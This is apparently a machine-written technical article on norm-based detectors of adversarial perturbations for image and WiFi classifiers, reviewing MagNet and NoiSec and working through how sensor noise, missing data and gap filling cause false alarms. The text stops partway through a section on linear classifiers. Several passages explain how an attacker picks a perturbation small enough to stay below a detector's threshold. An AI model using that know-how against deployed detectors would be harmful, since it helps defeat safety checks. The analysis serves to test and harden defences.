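# Why norm-based detectors of adversarial perturbations fail: benign sensor noise, missing data and small attacks

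## How a norm-based detector works and how it is said to fail

A norm-based detector is a program that protects a machine-learning model from tampered inputs. It estimates how far an input departs from a clean one, expresses the size of that departure as a single number, the norm, and raises an alarm when the norm exceeds a threshold. The inputs can be photographs, sound recordings, X-ray images or radio receiver readings. The model is usually a classifier, a neural network that assigns each input to one of several classes.

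The tampering is an adversarial perturbation, a change to an input that an attacker computes to make the model give a wrong output. The altered input is called an adversarial example. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, reprints the most famous one. A network correctly classified a photograph as a panda, but after an attacker's program added faint noise to the picture, the network classified it as a gibbon with high confidence. Signals that no human looks at can be attacked in the same way. In June 2026, *Noise, Why Can’t You Bend?* by Shahriar, Wang and colleagues gave the example of a house that recognises gestures from the way a moving body disturbs WiFi signals. An attacker who slightly alters the received signal could make the system mistake the gesture for "turn on the light" for the command to open the door.

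### The change and its size

The detector rests on an additive model of the input:

x = s + δ

Here x is the input that arrives, s is the clean signal and δ is the change. Wiyatno and colleagues also define a perturbation as the altered input minus the original. But δ is rarely zero, even when nobody is attacking. Benign noise is any unintended change to the signal. In their WiFi paper, Shahriar and colleagues distinguish between Gaussian noise (which approximates radio channel fluctuations and hardware distortions), impulse noise (rare but large errors, such as flipped bits) and burst noise (short clusters of distortion from faulty hardware or interference).

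Missing data also fits into the formula, but the size of δ depends on how the software was programmed to fill the gap. Suppose a temperature sensor drops out while the true temperature is 20 degrees. If the software writes a zero, δ at that position is −20. If it repeats the last reading of 19.8, δ is −0.2.

The WiFi paper defines benign noise as noise that does not affect the model's prediction. This definition is convenient for an experiment but too narrow for someone who has to approve a detector, because a fault that misleads the classifier by accident counts as neither benign nor adversarial.

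A norm turns δ, which may have thousands of entries, into one number. Take a change to three readings, δ = (3, −4, 0).

- The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes: 3 + 4 + 0 = 7.
- The L2 norm is the Euclidean length: the square root of 9 + 16 + 0, which is 5.
- The L-infinity norm is the largest single change: 4.

Different norms can rank the same two changes differently. Compared with (3, −4, 0), the change (5, 0, 0) has a smaller L1 norm, the same L2 norm and a larger L-infinity norm. None of the three norms depends on the sign or position of the values, so (0, 4, 3) has the same norms as (3, −4, 0). Researchers use this property to create a matched-norm control for testing detectors. They shuffle the values of an attack's perturbation, which usually stops it from working as an attack, and use the result as benign noise of exactly the same size.

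Epsilon, written ε, is the largest perturbation that an attack may use. Its size can be interpreted only if the norm and the scale of the data are known. A colour image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers in all. If these numbers range from 0 to 1, an L-infinity limit of 0.01 lets the attacker change each number by up to 0.01. Changing them all by the full 0.01 gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.55, and an L1 norm of about 31. An L2 limit of 0.01 would therefore be about 55 times stricter.

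To find a perturbation within the limit, most attackers use the gradient of the classifier's loss, which shows, for each input value, whether a small increase would raise or lower the classifier's error. The fast gradient sign method takes one step, moving every value by ε in the direction that raises the error: x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient). Iterative attacks, such as the basic iterative method and projected gradient descent, take many smaller steps, recompute the gradient after each one and pull the result back whenever it goes outside the ε limit.

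### Counting alarms and misses

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 benign inputs and 100 attacked inputs through a detector, and 10 of the benign inputs and 60 of the attacked inputs raise an alarm. The false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that raise an alarm, here 1%. Recall is the share of attacked inputs that raise an alarm, here 60%. Both figures depend on the detector's threshold, and raising the threshold lowers them or leaves them unchanged. Whether 1% is low depends on how many inputs the detector receives. At that rate, a camera that delivers 30 frames a second would set off 18 false alarms a minute.

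AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked input scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect separation. For example, if benign inputs score 1, 2 and 4 and attacked inputs score 3 and 5, the attacked input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

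A detector can have a high AUROC and still catch no attacks at an acceptable false positive rate. Suppose 2% of benign inputs score higher than every attack and the other 98% score lower than every attack. The AUROC is 0.98. But an operator who tolerates a false positive rate of only 1% must set the threshold among those top 2%, above all the attacks, so recall is zero. Recall at a stated false positive rate is therefore a better measure of these detectors than AUROC, which is only a rough guide.

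The figures also depend on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has complete access to the model, including its architecture and parameters. A black-box attacker lacks that access and either works from the model's outputs or computes the perturbation on a substitute model and hopes it also fools the target. An adaptive attacker also takes the detector into account, searching for a perturbation that fools the classifier without being detected.

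Researchers use the word "adaptive" inconsistently. *Let the Noise Speak* (Shahriar, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the NoiSec detector, uses it for an attacker who only raises or lowers ε. In the WiFi paper, by largely the same group, the adaptive attacker knows the whole detection method and minimises its anomaly score directly. The second attacker is much more dangerous, so a claim of robustness against "adaptive attacks" means little until the reader knows which one was tested.

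### Building the detector

Later papers use the design in *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) as their standard comparison. The system is old by current standards, and other researchers soon defeated it with attacks designed against it, but it is still the clearest example of how the parts fit together.

Before Meng and Chen built their detector, Jan Hendrik Metzen and colleagues had trained a neural network to tell normal images from attacked ones. The network mistook many normal images for attacks if it was trained on slight attacks, and missed slight attacks if it was trained on strong ones. Meng and Chen blamed these errors on the reliance on attack examples, so they decided to model only normal data. They conjectured that natural inputs lie on a thin sheet, or manifold, in the space of all possible inputs, and that adversarial examples mostly lie off it. An input's distance from the manifold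 should then indicate whether it is an attack.

The detector uses an autoencoder, a neural network trained to convert its input into an internal code and rebuild the input from that code. The builder trains it on normal examples until the average squared difference between input and output is small. It then accurately rebuilds inputs that resemble the training data and, ideally, rebuilds other inputs poorly. A denoising autoencoder is trained to recover the clean original from a noisy copy. MagNet's autoencoder for CIFAR-10 was of this kind, trained with weak Gaussian noise at a scale of 0.025.

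**Take the residual.** The residual is the input minus the detector's estimate of the clean input, and it stands in for the unknown δ. The substitution is only approximate. Write ŝ for the output of the autoencoder; then

residual = x − ŝ = δ + (s − ŝ)

The second term is the autoencoder's own error, which is present even when δ is zero because no network reproduces every detail of a photograph. Suppose this error has an L2 norm of 4 and an attacker adds a perturbation with a norm of 0.5. By the triangle inequality, the residual then has a norm between 3.5 and 4.5, so the attack may even lower the score.

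Residuals can also come from a filter or a physical model instead of an autoencoder. In the WiFi paper, Shahriar and colleagues also tried a low-pass filter and a filter based on the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites an array of readings as a sum of waves. In both cases they kept 98% of the frequency components as signal and took the highest 2% as noise. They describe such filters as a crude proxy because signal and noise overlap, but their own detector, which does not threshold a norm, lost little when they substituted either filter for the autoencoder. Filters need no training data, but a perturbation that varies smoothly ends up in the filter's estimate of the clean signal and hardly appears in the residual. Where engineers know the physics of a process, they can use a physical model. For a tank, the model computes the level from inflow and outflow, and the residual is the measured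 level minus the computed one.

The detector's score is the norm of the residual. Meng and Chen used both L1 and L2, because a norm with a higher exponent responds more to the largest difference at any pixel, while one with a lower exponent weights all pixels more evenly. They report that these two norms were enough in practice. Using both can catch changes that one alone would miss. For example, with thresholds of 12 for L1 and 1.5 for L2, a single spike of 3 in a 100-entry residual has a norm of 3 under both, so only the L2 detector raises an alarm. A change of 0.13 in every entry has an L1 norm of 13 and an L2 norm of 1.3, so only the L1 detector does.

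To set the threshold, the builder runs the detector on validation data, which are normal examples not used in training, and picks a value that keeps the false positive rate below a target. The workable rule is to take the lowest such threshold, since raising it further only lets more attacks through. Meng and Chen write that they select the *highest* such threshold, but that must be a slip, because alarms become rarer as the threshold rises, so any sufficiently high threshold would meet the target.

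On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the target false positive rate was 0.1% for each of the two norm detectors, and the validation set held 5,000 images. At most five normal images may therefore raise an alarm, so the builder can set the threshold at the sixth-highest score. Five images give only a rough estimate. With this threshold, the true false positive rate on further images from the same source will lie between about 0.04% and 0.23% in 95% of cases. A much larger limitation is that the procedure fixes the false positive rate only for data like the validation data. If the validation images came from a working sensor, the threshold does not guarantee the same rate on images from a failing one.

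### What the norm score could not do, and the two additions

Meng and Chen write that their detector works on adversarial examples with large reconstruction errors but becomes less effective when the error is small. They added two components to make up for this weakness.

The first method compares the classifier's output probabilities for an input before and after reconstruction. The autoencoder changes a normal input little, so the classifier should give nearly the same probabilities both times. Meng and Chen observed that for an adversarial input the probabilities can differ a great deal even when the two images are almost identical. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions and at most 0.69 (in natural logarithms). For example, if reconstruction moves a two-class classifier's output from (0.90, 0.10) to (0.88,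 0.12), the divergence is about 0.0005, whereas a move to (0.20, 0.80) gives about 0.28. The score does not directly depend on the size of the change to the image.

Classifiers often give one class a probability of almost exactly 1 both before and after reconstruction, so the divergence between the two outputs vanishes. Meng and Chen therefore divided the classifier's raw scores by a "temperature" T before turning them into probabilities. If the raw scores are (20, 0) before reconstruction and (10, 0) after it, the first class gets more than 0.9999 in both cases. With T = 10 it gets 0.88 before and 0.73 after, which is a measurable difference. They ran two such detectors on CIFAR-10, with temperatures of 10 and 40, because the lower temperature worked better against low-confidence attacks and the higher one against high-confidence attacks.

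MagNet's second addition, the reformer, passes each input that raises no alarm through an autoencoder and gives the classifier the reconstruction instead of the original. If a perturbation is too small to detect, the reconstruction may still remove enough of it for the classifier to get the answer right. Meng and Chen considered adding random noise to the input instead, but rejected the idea because it would disturb normal and adversarial inputs alike. So even in the original design, the norm threshold was meant to catch only large perturbations.

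### MagNet's thresholds and results

On MNIST, where the defence consisted of the two norm detectors and the reformer, accuracy on normal images fell from 99.4% to 99.1%. On CIFAR-10, Meng and Chen used one norm detector (L1) with a false positive target of 0.5%, the two output-comparison detectors with a target of 1% each, and the reformer. Accuracy on normal images fell from 90.6% to 86.8%, a reduction they call small. If the test images behaved like the validation images and each detector reached its false positive target, false alarms would account for at most 2.5 of the 3.8 points, and the reformer's changes to normal images would account for the rest.

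The table gives most of the results on attacked CIFAR-10 images. The column with the largest possible L2 norm is calculated from the stated limits. DeepFool and the Carlini attack have no fixed limit and instead search for a small perturbation that is just large enough to succeed.

| Attack | Limit | Largest possible L2 norm | Correct without defence | Detected or correct with MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
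| One-step | L-infinity, 0.025 | 1.39 | 46.0% | 99.9% |
| Iterative | L-infinity, 0.025 | 1.39 | 11.1% | 99.9% |
| Iterative | L-infinity, 0.010 | 0.55 | 28.6% | 96.0% |
| Iterative | L2, 0.50 | 0.50 | 6.6% | 83.3% |
| Iterative | L2, 0.25 | 0.25 | 18.4% | 76.3% |
| DeepFool (L-infinity) | none | | 4.5% | 93.4% |
| Carlini (L2) | none | | 0.0% | 93.7% |
| Carlini (L-infinity) | none | | 0.0% | 83.0% |

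The first two rows show how much an attacker gains from iteration at the same ε. Across the four iterative rows, MagNet did worse as the perturbation got smaller, although even the smallest cut the undefended classifier's accuracy to 18.4%. The rows with L2 ceilings of 0.55 and 0.50 differ by more than their sizes would suggest. This is probably because an attack with an L2 limit concentrates on the pixels that matter most, which gives it a smaller L1 norm, the norm this detector measured.

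In the last column, Meng and Chen counted an attacked image as a success if any detector raised an alarm or if the classifier got the image right after the reformer had cleaned it. That is a fair measure of a complete defence, but it is not recall, so the table doesn't show how many attacks the norm score caught. The MNIST figures, above 99% for nine attacks out of ten and 92.0% for the tenth, have the same limitation. Some of those attacks also barely worked against the undefended classifier, which was still right 96.8% of the time under the weakest one.

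A further experiment on CIFAR-10 shows more clearly what each part contributes. The Carlini attack has a confidence setting. Raising it increases both the fooled classifier's confidence in its wrong answer and the size of the perturbation. The detectors stopped most of the attacks at high confidence, while the reformer stopped most of them at low confidence, where perturbations are small. Performance dipped at the settings in between, where the reformer had begun to fail and the detectors had not yet begun to respond. Meng and Chen call this dip a window of opportunity for the attacker, though their combined measure stayed above 80% at every setting.

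All of this assumes an attacker who knows the classifier but not the defence. Meng and Chen call this a black-box attack, though it is more commonly called a white-box attack on the classifier by someone unaware of the detector. When they let the attacker compute perturbations with full knowledge of the reformer, accuracy fell to practically zero. They then had the defender pick at random from a pool of eight autoencoders, which restored accuracy to about 80% as long as the attacker had prepared for only one of them. However, they removed the detectors for this test because the Carlini attack could handle only one network at a time. Their reported experiments therefore do not include the most serious threat to a norm threshold, an attacker who tries to keep the residual small.

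### The two failure claims

In June 2024, seven years after MagNet, Shahriar and colleagues argued against norm thresholds in general in the first version of their NoiSec paper. NoiSec also computes a residual with a denoising autoencoder, but it then uses the features that the classifier extracts from the residual instead of the residual's size. They justified this extra step by arguing that the L1 or L2 norm of the residual fails in two ways.

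The first failure is a false alarm, which can occur when a malfunctioning sensor, missing data or a natural transformation of the input makes the benign residual so large that its norm looks like that of an attack. The published 2025 version keeps this premise, stating that benign noise is normally negligible but "sometimes can be noticeably high due to environmental conditions or sensor inaccuracies".

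The second failure is that the detector misses an attack. The attacker chooses ε and can make it small enough to keep the norm of the residual within the range that benign inputs produce.

In the earlier example, the autoencoder's own error has an L2 norm of 4. Assume that this norm stays the same whatever happens to the input, and that the threshold is 5. A sensor fault with a norm of 10 gives a residual of at least 6 and raises an alarm. An adversarial perturbation with a norm of up to 1 gives a residual of at most 5 and never raises one. To stop the false alarms, the operator might raise the threshold to 14, which silences every fault of that size but also lets through any attack with a norm of up to 10. A single threshold cannot prevent both false alarms and missed attacks, and the trade-off gets worse the less the operator knows about the strength of the benign noise at the time of the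 test. Engineers call this lack of knowledge noise-level uncertainty.

Both claims are plainly right about what can happen, but the NoiSec experiments provide little evidence of how often the first problem occurs or how much it matters. In the tests on adversarial attacks, the benign inputs contain no broken sensors and no gaps in the data. Shahriar and colleagues made these inputs by shuffling the attack's own perturbations, and they state as an assumption, "for practical purposes", that benign noise is as large as malicious noise. The two norms therefore overlap by design, so the tests do not show how often real equipment produces that overlap.

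The second claim also leaves open whether a perturbation small enough to evade the detector would be strong enough to fool the classifier. The 2025 paper acknowledges this when it describes an attacker who starts with very weak perturbations to probe the system, and it argues that a defender should want to catch such attempts even when they fail. An operator who cares only about wrong outputs may disagree, because for that operator the miss is serious only if some perturbation is both below the threshold and strong enough to change the classifier's answer.

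## False alarms from sensor noise and missing data

Anyone who knows the size of the input can estimate, before running experiments, whether a benign disturbance could be as large as an attack.

### Norms of noise, gaps and attacks

Let d be the number of values in the input.

- Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of s has an L2 norm of about s√d and an L1 norm of about 0.8·s·d. The squared errors average s² and the absolute errors average about 0.8·s.
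- A fault that makes k values wrong by m each has an L2 norm of m√k and an L1 norm of m·k.
- A dense attack that moves every value by e has an L2 norm of e√d and an L1 norm of e·d.

The table applies these formulas to a 32 × 32 colour image, which has 3,072 values between 0 and 1. The attack moves each value by 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The three faults occur in mid-grey areas, so a value stuck at 0 or 1 is wrong by 0.5.

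| Change | Values affected | L2 norm | L1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense attack, e = 8/255 | 3,072 | 1.74 | 96 |
| Gaussian noise, s = 0.05 | 3,072 | 2.77 | 123 |
| 8 × 8 block set to zero in all three channels | 192 | 6.9 | 96 |
| Four dead pixels | 12 | 1.73 | 6 |
| 1% of values flipped to 0 or 1 | about 31 | 2.77 | 15 |

In L2, every fault in the table is at least as large as the attack, except the dead pixels, which are 0.01 smaller. In L1, the missing block is the same size as the attack, but the dead pixels and the flipped values are much smaller.

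L2 is more sensitive than L1 to concentrated faults because it squares each error before adding. The four dead pixels contribute a total absolute change of 6. Spreading that total evenly over all 3,072 values would lower the L2 norm from 1.73 to 0.11. A fault with errors of size m matches a dense attack that changes every value by e in L1 when the fault affects a share e/m of the values, and in L2 when it affects a share of only (e/m)². With e = 8/255 and m = 0.5, those shares are 6.3% and 0.4%. The shares don't depend on image size, so a larger image needs proportionally more dead pixels to match the attack.

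An operator who expects dead pixels might therefore prefer L1. But an L1 detector is just as unlikely to flag an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount. Using both norms catches these attacks, but it also produces the false alarms of both.

The attacks in published tests are often much smaller than 8/255. In the *NoiSec* (2024) experiments, three of the gradient attacks had an L2 norm of 0.28, a tenth of the norm of the Gaussian noise (s = 0.05) used to train the autoencoder. Shahriar and colleagues also tested a backdoor, a hidden rule planted during training that makes the classifier give a chosen answer when the input contains a certain mark. The mark was a yellow square of 2 × 2 pixels with an L2 norm of 2.83. Four neighbouring pixels that failed badly enough could produce a change of the same size.

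### Where benign residuals come from

Even a camera in perfect order produces noise. Light arrives as separate photons, and their random number causes shot noise, which grows with brightness. Heat and the readout electronics add noise that is present even in the dark. Abdelhamed, Lin and Brown, in *A High-Quality Denoising Dataset for Smartphone Cameras*, describe both with one formula:

variance = β₁ · brightness + β₂

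For one scene taken with an LG G4 phone at ISO 100, a low sensitivity setting, the noise parameters are β₁ = 0.000401 and β₂ = 0.000003. At ISO 800 they are 0.00298 and 0.00004. For a mid-grey area with a brightness of 0.5, the standard deviation of the noise rises from 0.014 to 0.039. Over 3,072 sensor values, the L2 norm of the noise rises from 0.79 to 2.17 and the L1 norm from 35 to 96. So a working phone that raises its ISO setting at dusk can produce noise as large as the 8/255 attack in either norm.

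Some of a sensor's error forms a fixed pattern, called dark shading. *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (2026) reports that this pattern is small at each pixel but becomes the dominant noise in short exposures once software brightens the picture. Later processing also changes the noise. Most sensors record only one colour at each pixel, and the camera calculates the other two from neighbouring pixels. *Deep Universal Blind Image Denoising* (2021) notes that this step correlates the noise between neighbours. The formula for L2 still gives roughly the right average, but an autoencoder trained on independent noise may reproduce the resulting blotches as if they were texture, which keeps them out of the residual.

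Abdelhamed and colleagues measured how many pixels are defective in five phone models. They averaged 500 frames taken in darkness and counted every pixel outside the range expected for 99.9% of healthy ones. The defective share ranged from 0.05% to 1.86%. If each defective pixel is off by 0.5, the defects match the attack in L2 when they affect 0.4% of pixels, which is below the highest share measured. Matching it in L1 would take 6.3%. However, the test also counts pixels that are only slightly off, and camera software can repair known defects before it saves the picture.

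Impulse noise and burst noise have the same norm if their errors have the same sizes, but the autoencoder may treat them differently. It probably removes a lone spike, so the whole spike appears in the residual, whereas a burst can look like a real event and remain in the estimate of the clean input.

Compression and rounding also add errors. The error from rounding to 255 brightness steps is harmless, with an L2 norm of about 0.06 for the small image, but heavy compression adds much more. At a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 30 decibels, where a higher figure means less error, the compression error has almost the same L2 norm as the 8/255 attack.

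Sensors also drift or freeze by accident, and a detector's score doesn't show whether a disturbance was deliberate. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, altered recorded data from a sodium test loop with 143 measurement channels to imitate attacks. One disturbance held sensors at a fixed value outside their usual range. A detector based on a statistical model's reconstruction error separated these samples from normal ones with an AUROC of 1.0000, and an autoencoder reached 0.9652. A sensor that accidentally froze at the same value would produce the same readings and the same score.

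The autoencoder's reconstruction error also varies with the subject of the picture. If the typical error is 0.01 per value on a plain sky and 0.05 on dense foliage, the clean foliage has an L2 residual of 2.77. The sky under the 8/255 attack has a residual of only about 1.82, because the reconstruction error and the perturbation are unrelated and so combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. The detector therefore gives the clean picture a higher anomaly score than the attacked one. Testers should include detailed, noise-free images among the benign inputs and measure their false positive rate separately.

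The autoencoder may also copy part of a fault into its output, so the formulas give the size of the change to the input but only a first estimate of the score. To get the actual score, the tester has to insert the fault into recorded inputs and run the detector.

### Noise levels measured in real cameras

The Smartphone Image Denoising Dataset, or SIDD, which Abdelhamed and colleagues built, gives an idea of how strong camera noise is in practice. They photographed 10 indoor scenes with five phones at ISO settings from 50 to 10,000 and took 150 pictures in a row for each setting. By aligning and combining each series they estimated the noise-free picture, and then measured how far single shots departed from it. For values between 0 and 1, a PSNR converts to a typical error per value:

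s = 10^(−PSNR/20)

The next table converts average PSNRs for SIDD and the earlier Darmstadt Noise Dataset. Raw data come straight from the sensor, while finished pictures have gone through the camera's colour and brightness processing. The L1 column assumes roughly Gaussian errors. The last two rows use noise levels before clipping from ImageNet-C, a synthetic benchmark.

| Data | PSNR | s | L2 norm, 3,072 values | L1 norm, 3,072 values |
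|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darmstadt, raw | 39.39 | 0.011 | 0.59 | 26 |
| SIDD, raw | 36.70 | 0.015 | 0.81 | 36 |
| Darmstadt, finished | 29.98 | 0.032 | 1.76 | 78 |
| SIDD, finished | 19.71 | 0.103 | 5.73 | 253 |
| ImageNet-C, weakest Gaussian noise | | 0.08 | 4.43 | 196 |
| ImageNet-C, strongest Gaussian noise | | 0.38 | 21.1 | 931 |

The noise in the finished Darmstadt pictures has almost exactly the same L2 norm as the 8/255 attack, although Abdelhamed and colleagues describe most of that collection as having low noise and normal lighting. In the finished SIDD pictures, the norm is more than three times as large as the attack's. The SIDD team deliberately included dim scenes and high ISO settings, so this average does not represent everyday phone photos.

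The SIDD figure also depends heavily on how researchers select and process the pictures. *Deep Contrastive Patch-Based Subspace Learning for Camera Image Signal Processing* (2021) reports 31.18 decibels for 40 noisy finished pictures from the same dataset. That corresponds to s = 0.028 and an L2 norm of 1.53, slightly below the attack's. A builder should measure noise at the detector's input.

These norms apply to a small crop at full resolution, and shrinking a photograph reduces the noise. If software shrinks a large photograph to 32 × 32 pixels by averaging 1,024 pixels into one, independent noise falls by a factor of 32, and even the SIDD level of 0.103 drops to about 0.003. Camera noise as strong as an attack will therefore be rare for a detector that works on thumbnails, but it may occur every evening for one that inspects full-resolution crops.

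ImageNet-C, which researchers use to test classifiers, contains 15 kinds of image corruption at five levels of severity. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) lists its Gaussian noise levels as 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38. Even the weakest has about 2.5 times the L2 norm of the 8/255 attack. Clipping values to the range from 0 to 1 reduces the L2 norm of the strongest level from 21.1 to about 17.6 for a mid-grey image. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), which introduced the benchmark, describes the severities as ranging from "negligible to pulverizing". These levels suit a stress test, but they don't indicate how often an operator will meet such noise, because they don't come from a survey of real cameras.

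### Lost packets and silent stations

WiFi sensing routinely loses data. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Finding the Missing Data*, recorded hand gestures with a cheap receiver 1.5 metres from its transmitter, a home router. The receiver was supposed to collect 100 packets a second, each with readings on 52 radio frequencies. On average, 14.51% of the data went missing, and the loss within a single second ranged from 1% to 70%.

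These rates convert directly into norms if the software fills the gaps with zeros. *Multi-Station WiFi CSI Sensing Framework Robust to Station-wise Feature Missingness* (Kayano, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) scales the readings in each packet so that their average square is 1. Every packet then has the same L2 norm, so losing a share p of the packets produces a change whose L2 norm is √p times that of the whole signal. At a loss of 1% the change is 10% of the signal, at 14.51% it is 38%, and at 70% it is 84%. An attack that alters every reading by 0.03 changes the signal by 3%, less than a third of the change from losing one packet in a hundred. Under L1, missing data is again smaller relative to the attack, and at least three packets in a hundred must be lost to match it.

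Longer outages also occur. Kayano and colleagues report that irregular timing can leave gaps of several hundred milliseconds in a stream. They also report that in a system with several transmitting stations, one station may send nothing for seconds because its applications have no data to transmit, and they fill in its missing values with zeros. If one of four equally scaled stations falls silent, the L2 norm of the resulting change is half that of the signal.

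A tester who relies on public data may miss false alarms caused by missing data. *Resource-Efficient Wi-Fi CSI-Based Sensing via Exploiting the Age of Samples* (2026) points out that researchers collected most public WiFi sensing datasets without other traffic on the network. The paper simulates random loss by dropping each sample independently with a fixed probability. At moderate loss rates, this mostly creates short gaps, which are much easier to fill than long ones.

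### Filling the gaps

The values used to fill a gap can change the score more than the gap itself does. For example, suppose a signal of 100 readings swings smoothly between 0.3 and 0.7, completing a cycle every 40 readings. A gap of either 4 or 20 readings begins while the signal is rising, just after a reading of 0.64. An attack that moves all 100 readings by 0.03 has an L2 norm of 0.30 and an L1 norm of 3.0.

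| Filler | L2, 4 lost | L1, 4 lost | L2, 20 lost | L1, 20 lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.36 | 2.73 | 2.66 | 11.7 |
| Long-run mean (0.5) | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.54 |
| Last value | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 1.94 |
| Straight line across the gap | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.47 | 1.86 |
| Mask (gap left out of the norm) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Filling the short gap by repeating the last value or drawing a straight line changes the input far less than the attack does. For the long gap, every filler except the mask changes the input more than the attack in L2, but only zeros do so in L1. Zeros change the input most when the signal is far from zero, as room temperature is. If the software has already centred the data on zero, filling with zeros is the same as filling with the mean.

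Straight-line filling also needs the first reading after the gap, and a live detector may not be able to wait for it. Kayano and colleagues warn that interpolation across several seconds introduces unrealistic artefacts. *FuseFi* (2025) adds that basic interpolation or padding can blur the traces of movement that a WiFi sensor is meant to detect.

Repeating the last value also removes the normal noise between readings, so a detector that scores changes from one reading to the next gives a frozen stretch an unusually low score. In Blakely's plant data, such a detector tended to score pinned sensors as less anomalous than healthy ones, with an AUROC between 0.440 and 0.447.

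A trained model can fill gaps more accurately. Zhao and colleagues deleted a further 15% of their readings, and a neural network reconstructed them from the rest with lower errors than three standard interpolation methods. Their network can fill only the gaps or replace the whole sequence with its own output. Full replacement is risky for a detector because the model may smooth away an attacker's changes before the detector measures them. It is safer to fill only the missing positions and keep a record of them.

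Preprocessing can also spread a local fault over the whole input. At CERN, the particle physics laboratory, a classifier helps operators align crystals that deflect stray particles from the beam. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues, 2026) describes the classifier's preprocessing, which subtracts the mean of each window of readings, divides by the standard deviation and then adds zeros to reach a fixed length. Suppose a window of 100 readings has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and one reading jumps from 0 to 20. The standard deviation rises to about 2.2, so dividing by it shrinks all the other readings to less than half their size. The L1 norm of the change rises from 20 to about 53, while its L2 norm falls from 20 to about 10. An L1 threshold might therefore tolerate the fault before this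 step but not after it. Calculating the mean and standard deviation without the faulty value keeps the fault from affecting the other readings.

### When a clean threshold meets noisier data

An idealised detector might have a residual that contains only Gaussian noise. If the noise on each of 3,072 values has a standard deviation of s = 0.03 during calibration, the average L2 norm is 1.66. The norm's standard deviation across inputs is only about 0.02, because the random errors in thousands of values largely even out. A threshold of 1.73 therefore gives a false positive rate of 0.1%.

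If s rises to 0.031, about 32% of benign inputs raise an alarm, and at 0.032 about 98% do. Blakely considers detectors that decide every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, such a detector raises about three false alarms daily, and a 3% increase in noise would raise that to more than 900. With real data, the false alarm rate rises less abruptly because the autoencoder's error differs between images, which spreads out the benign scores. But the rate still rises with noise, so a threshold that works on validation data can fail after a small change in lighting, temperature or equipment.

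Benign readings can drift enough in three weeks to cause false alarms. *Raw-Curve Quantum Fingerprints* (Ma, Meng and colleagues, 2026) identifies quantum processors from their measurement readings, using the Mahalanobis distance as its score. This is in effect an L2 norm calculated after rescaling the data by their usual spread and correlations. On one processor, the benign training samples had an average distance of 5.84 with a standard deviation of 0.12. Later benign samples had a median of 8.32 and an average of 13.28, partly because of one outlier above 40. A threshold three standard deviations above the training average would be 6.20, and more than half of the later samples would exceed it. Only 25 samples came from this processor, so the training distances may understate the normal spread. On another processor, the average fell from 8.42 to 7.06. A downward drift causes no false alarms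 but lets a larger attack stay below a fixed threshold.

Calibration data may also omit some operating conditions entirely. Blakely divided the plant's record into 2,796 segments, of which 96.4% were steady operation and none were a startup, a shutdown or a period of trouble. A threshold set on such a record is untested in the conditions where readings are likely to look odd.

Raising the threshold reduces these false alarms but lets larger attacks go undetected. To keep the idealised detector's false alarms at 0.1% when s reaches 0.05, the operator has to raise the threshold from 1.73 to 2.88. But the noise is still 0.03 most of the time, and at that level an attack needs an L2 norm of about 2.35 to reach the new threshold, compared with about 0.47 for the old one. A dense attack would have to move every value by almost 11/255 to reach the new threshold, up from 2/255 for the old one.

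Even infrequent noisy periods can have this effect. If only 5% of inputs have the stronger noise, a total false positive rate of 0.1% allows alarms on at most 2% of them, which still requires a threshold of 2.84. The same threshold determines the detector's sensitivity on the other 95% of inputs.

### Where a flag or a mask removes the problem

When the system knows which values are missing or broken, it can leave them out of the norm. Packet timestamps can show which packets were lost, a sensor driver can report a fault code, and dark frames can be used to map dead pixels. The detector then takes the norm over the remaining n values and divides L1 by n or L2 by √n, so scores stay comparable when the number of valid values changes. Without this correction, losing 14.5% of the values would lower the L2 norm of a dense attack by about 7.5% and make the attack slightly easier to miss.

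Masking only the norm may not be enough, because the autoencoder still receives filler values in the gap. These can distort its output at neighbouring positions, where the readings are valid and count towards the score. The builder should therefore train the autoencoder on inputs with artificial gaps and give it the mask as an extra input. Kayano and colleagues use a related method, hiding whole stations during training so that their sensing model learns to work without them.

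Noise that affects every value cannot be masked out, but the system may know how strong it is. Android phones report β₁ and β₂ with each picture, and Abdelhamed and colleagues found these figures accurate when compared with an independent estimate. A detector could use them to set a threshold for each picture, 1.73 when s is 0.03 and 2.88 when s is 0.05, instead of always using 2.88. This does not help with unreported faults, such as slow drift, interference or a sensor that freezes at a plausible value.

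Any mask applied to the detector's input must also be applied to the classifier's. Otherwise, an attacker who can get a position falsely flagged as faulty can change its value by any amount, and the classifier will read it while the detector ignores it. Even with a shared mask, someone who can jam a radio link or disconnect a sensor can remove information. The detector should therefore count missing values separately and report an unusual number of them to maintenance as a fault, even when the norm of the remaining values is within its usual range.

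## How small a successful attack can be

A perturbation much smaller than harmless noise can change a classifier's answer, because the effect depends on direction as well as size. Noise moves an input in a random direction, and in a space with thousands of dimensions nearly every direction has little effect on the classifier's output. An attacker looks for the direction with the greatest effect.

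### A linear classifier

The simplest classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and chooses between two classes by the sign of the total:

score = w · x + b

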